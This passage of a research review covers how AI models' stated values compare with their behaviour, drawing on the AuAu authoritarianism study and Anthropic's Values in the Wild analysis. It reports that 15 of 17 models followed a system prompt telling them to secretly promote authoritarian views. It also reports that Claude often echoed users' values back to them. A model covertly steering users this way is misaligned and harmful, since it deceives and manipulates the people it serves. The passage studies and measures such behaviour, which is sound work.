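Verbosity is not a value, but attitudes to authority are part of several value surveys. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, measured authoritarianism, which they define as submission to authority, support for harming people when authorities approve, and strong attachment to traditional norms. They tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four ways:

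- closed questionnaires, in which the models rated their agreement with statements from 15 published scales
- the same statements with written answers, which three other models judged
- 120 short scenarios with five possible actions
- 1,000 realistic writing requests, such as a policy statement about politics in Saudi Arabia, where another model judged whether the text endorsed authoritarian views

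All the models often gave authoritarian answers on the questionnaires, but much less often in response to the realistic requests. For 14 of the models, the researchers then checked whether the more authoritarian ones on each of the first three tests also wrote more authoritarian texts.

| Test | Correlation with realistic requests | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaires | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
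| Written answers to the same statements | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Scenarios | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The closed questionnaires had no measurable predictive value, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that written answers predict better. There was also little variation between models to predict, since the share of authoritarian texts only ranged from about 1 to 8 percent.

The correlation of 0.65 may also be too high because related models judged both tests. Gemma 4 was one of the three judges of the written answers, and a further-trained version of Gemma 4 judged the realistic texts. If Gemma is biased against a certain style of writing, models with that style would score high on both tests.

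The three judges together missed most authoritarian answers. They recognised 38 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for such errors with the formula

True share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the judges flag 10 percent of a model's answers, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 20 percent. If the judges recognise only 30 percent of authoritarian answers, rather than 38 percent, the estimate rises to 26 percent. The correction works on average, but it makes the estimates sensitive to small errors in the two rates.

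Reversing the order of the answer options had little effect on overall scores. On the closed questionnaires, the average share of authoritarian answers rose by 0.03, and the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. These scores are more consistent than many earlier results, but this does not mean that individual answers were stable. The scales include statements both for and against authority, so a bias towards the last option partly cancels out in the total.

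Instructions from whoever runs a service can matter more than a model's default answers. When a system prompt told 17 models to secretly promote authoritarian views, all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 did so. Users of those 15 models would not have learned of this risk from a survey of the models' default answers.

### Values in conversations with Claude

Observing models in ordinary use avoids the need to invent realistic tests. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) analysed conversations that people had with the company's model, Claude, during one week in February 2025. About nine in ten were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. From a random sample of 700,000 conversations, the researchers kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts.

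Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each reply. Any normative consideration that appeared to influence the reply counted as a value. If a user complained that his job did not match his skills and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers checked a sample and judged 98.8 percent of its labels accurate.

The analysis found 3,307 different values expressed by Claude. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of conversations. The analysis also found 2,483 values expressed by users, but the two counts are not comparable because it included implied values for Claude and only explicitly stated ones for users.

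Many of Claude's values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude also tended to repeat users' positive values, so a user who mentioned authenticity often got a reply about authenticity. It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 percent of conversations, mostly when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

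The researchers measured these associations by comparing how often a value appeared in a context with how often it would appear there by chance. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are about relationships and 500 contain "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about five conversations would have both. If 50 have both, the difference divided by its standard error is about 20, which is very strong evidence of an association. This number measures how certain the association is more than how strong it is, because it grows with the sample. With a quarter as many conversations and the same proportions, it would be about 10.

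An association of this kind cannot show what caused the reply. Claude may have mentioned boundaries because it prioritizes them, because the user's problem was about boundaries, or because most texts on relationships mention them. It may have written about authenticity because it holds that value stably or because the user brought it up first. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to send Claude the same request many times and randomly change only the values that the user mentions.

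The labels create another difficulty. A Claude model assigned them to replies that mostly came from the same model, so it may have used the terms it learned for describing itself. Many common labels, such as clarity and thoroughness, also describe the quality of the service rather than a priority among competing goods. Huang, Durmus and colleagues show what Claude's replies emphasise in practice, but did not compare this with its answers to a value survey.

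### Whether people are more consistent

People also often fail to act on their stated values. Shen and colleagues note that social scientists have documented this especially well for environmental values, where circumstances and social pressure can stop people from acting on them. For example, a commuter who cares about the climate may drive to work because there is no bus.

The Reddit dilemmas allow the most direct comparison between people and models. The correlation between survey answers and choices was 0.41 for people, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from the models' 0.32. People's choices were also noisy. When they saw the same question again with the options in a different order, they picked the same action only 69.4 percent of the time. The correlation below 0.3 in Kovač and colleagues' donation task is not clear evidence of a larger gap between answers and behaviour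 in models either, because both measures were so noisy. These results therefore do not show that models' behaviour matches their survey answers less closely than people's does.

The causes probably differ, though, since fatigue and lack of money do not stop a model from doing a good deed. Contreras suggests that developers train models to describe themselves as helpful assistants, but that this training does not make the models behave as described. His results fit this explanation, but he did not test it by comparing models before and after such training.

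### Surveys as a measure of endorsed norms

A defender of value surveys could reply that the surveys measure the norms a model endorses, whether or not it follows them. A man who never gives to charity may sincerely believe that people should, and his belief matters if his children ask him for advice. Similarly, the norms a model endorses matter because many people ask models what is right.

There is evidence that models have such norms. Their PVQ profiles were almost the same in English and Chinese, and in *STONIC* their ratings of responses predicted which ones they would choose. A researcher who reports that a model endorses benevolence more than power is therefore describing a real feature of the model, provided the result also holds when the format changes.

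Contreras's statements and scenarios produced unrelated rankings of the models, so a researcher could not tell from them which models endorse caution most. The response biases that Meyer and colleagues found can also make a model's preference for high numbers look like an endorsement.

A company that has measured its assistant's norms well may be able to predict how the assistant will answer an employee who asks whether breaking a rule is acceptable. But to learn whether the assistant itself follows the rules, the company has to give it tasks that it could finish faster by breaking one. None of these comparisons between questionnaires and behaviour included such a task.
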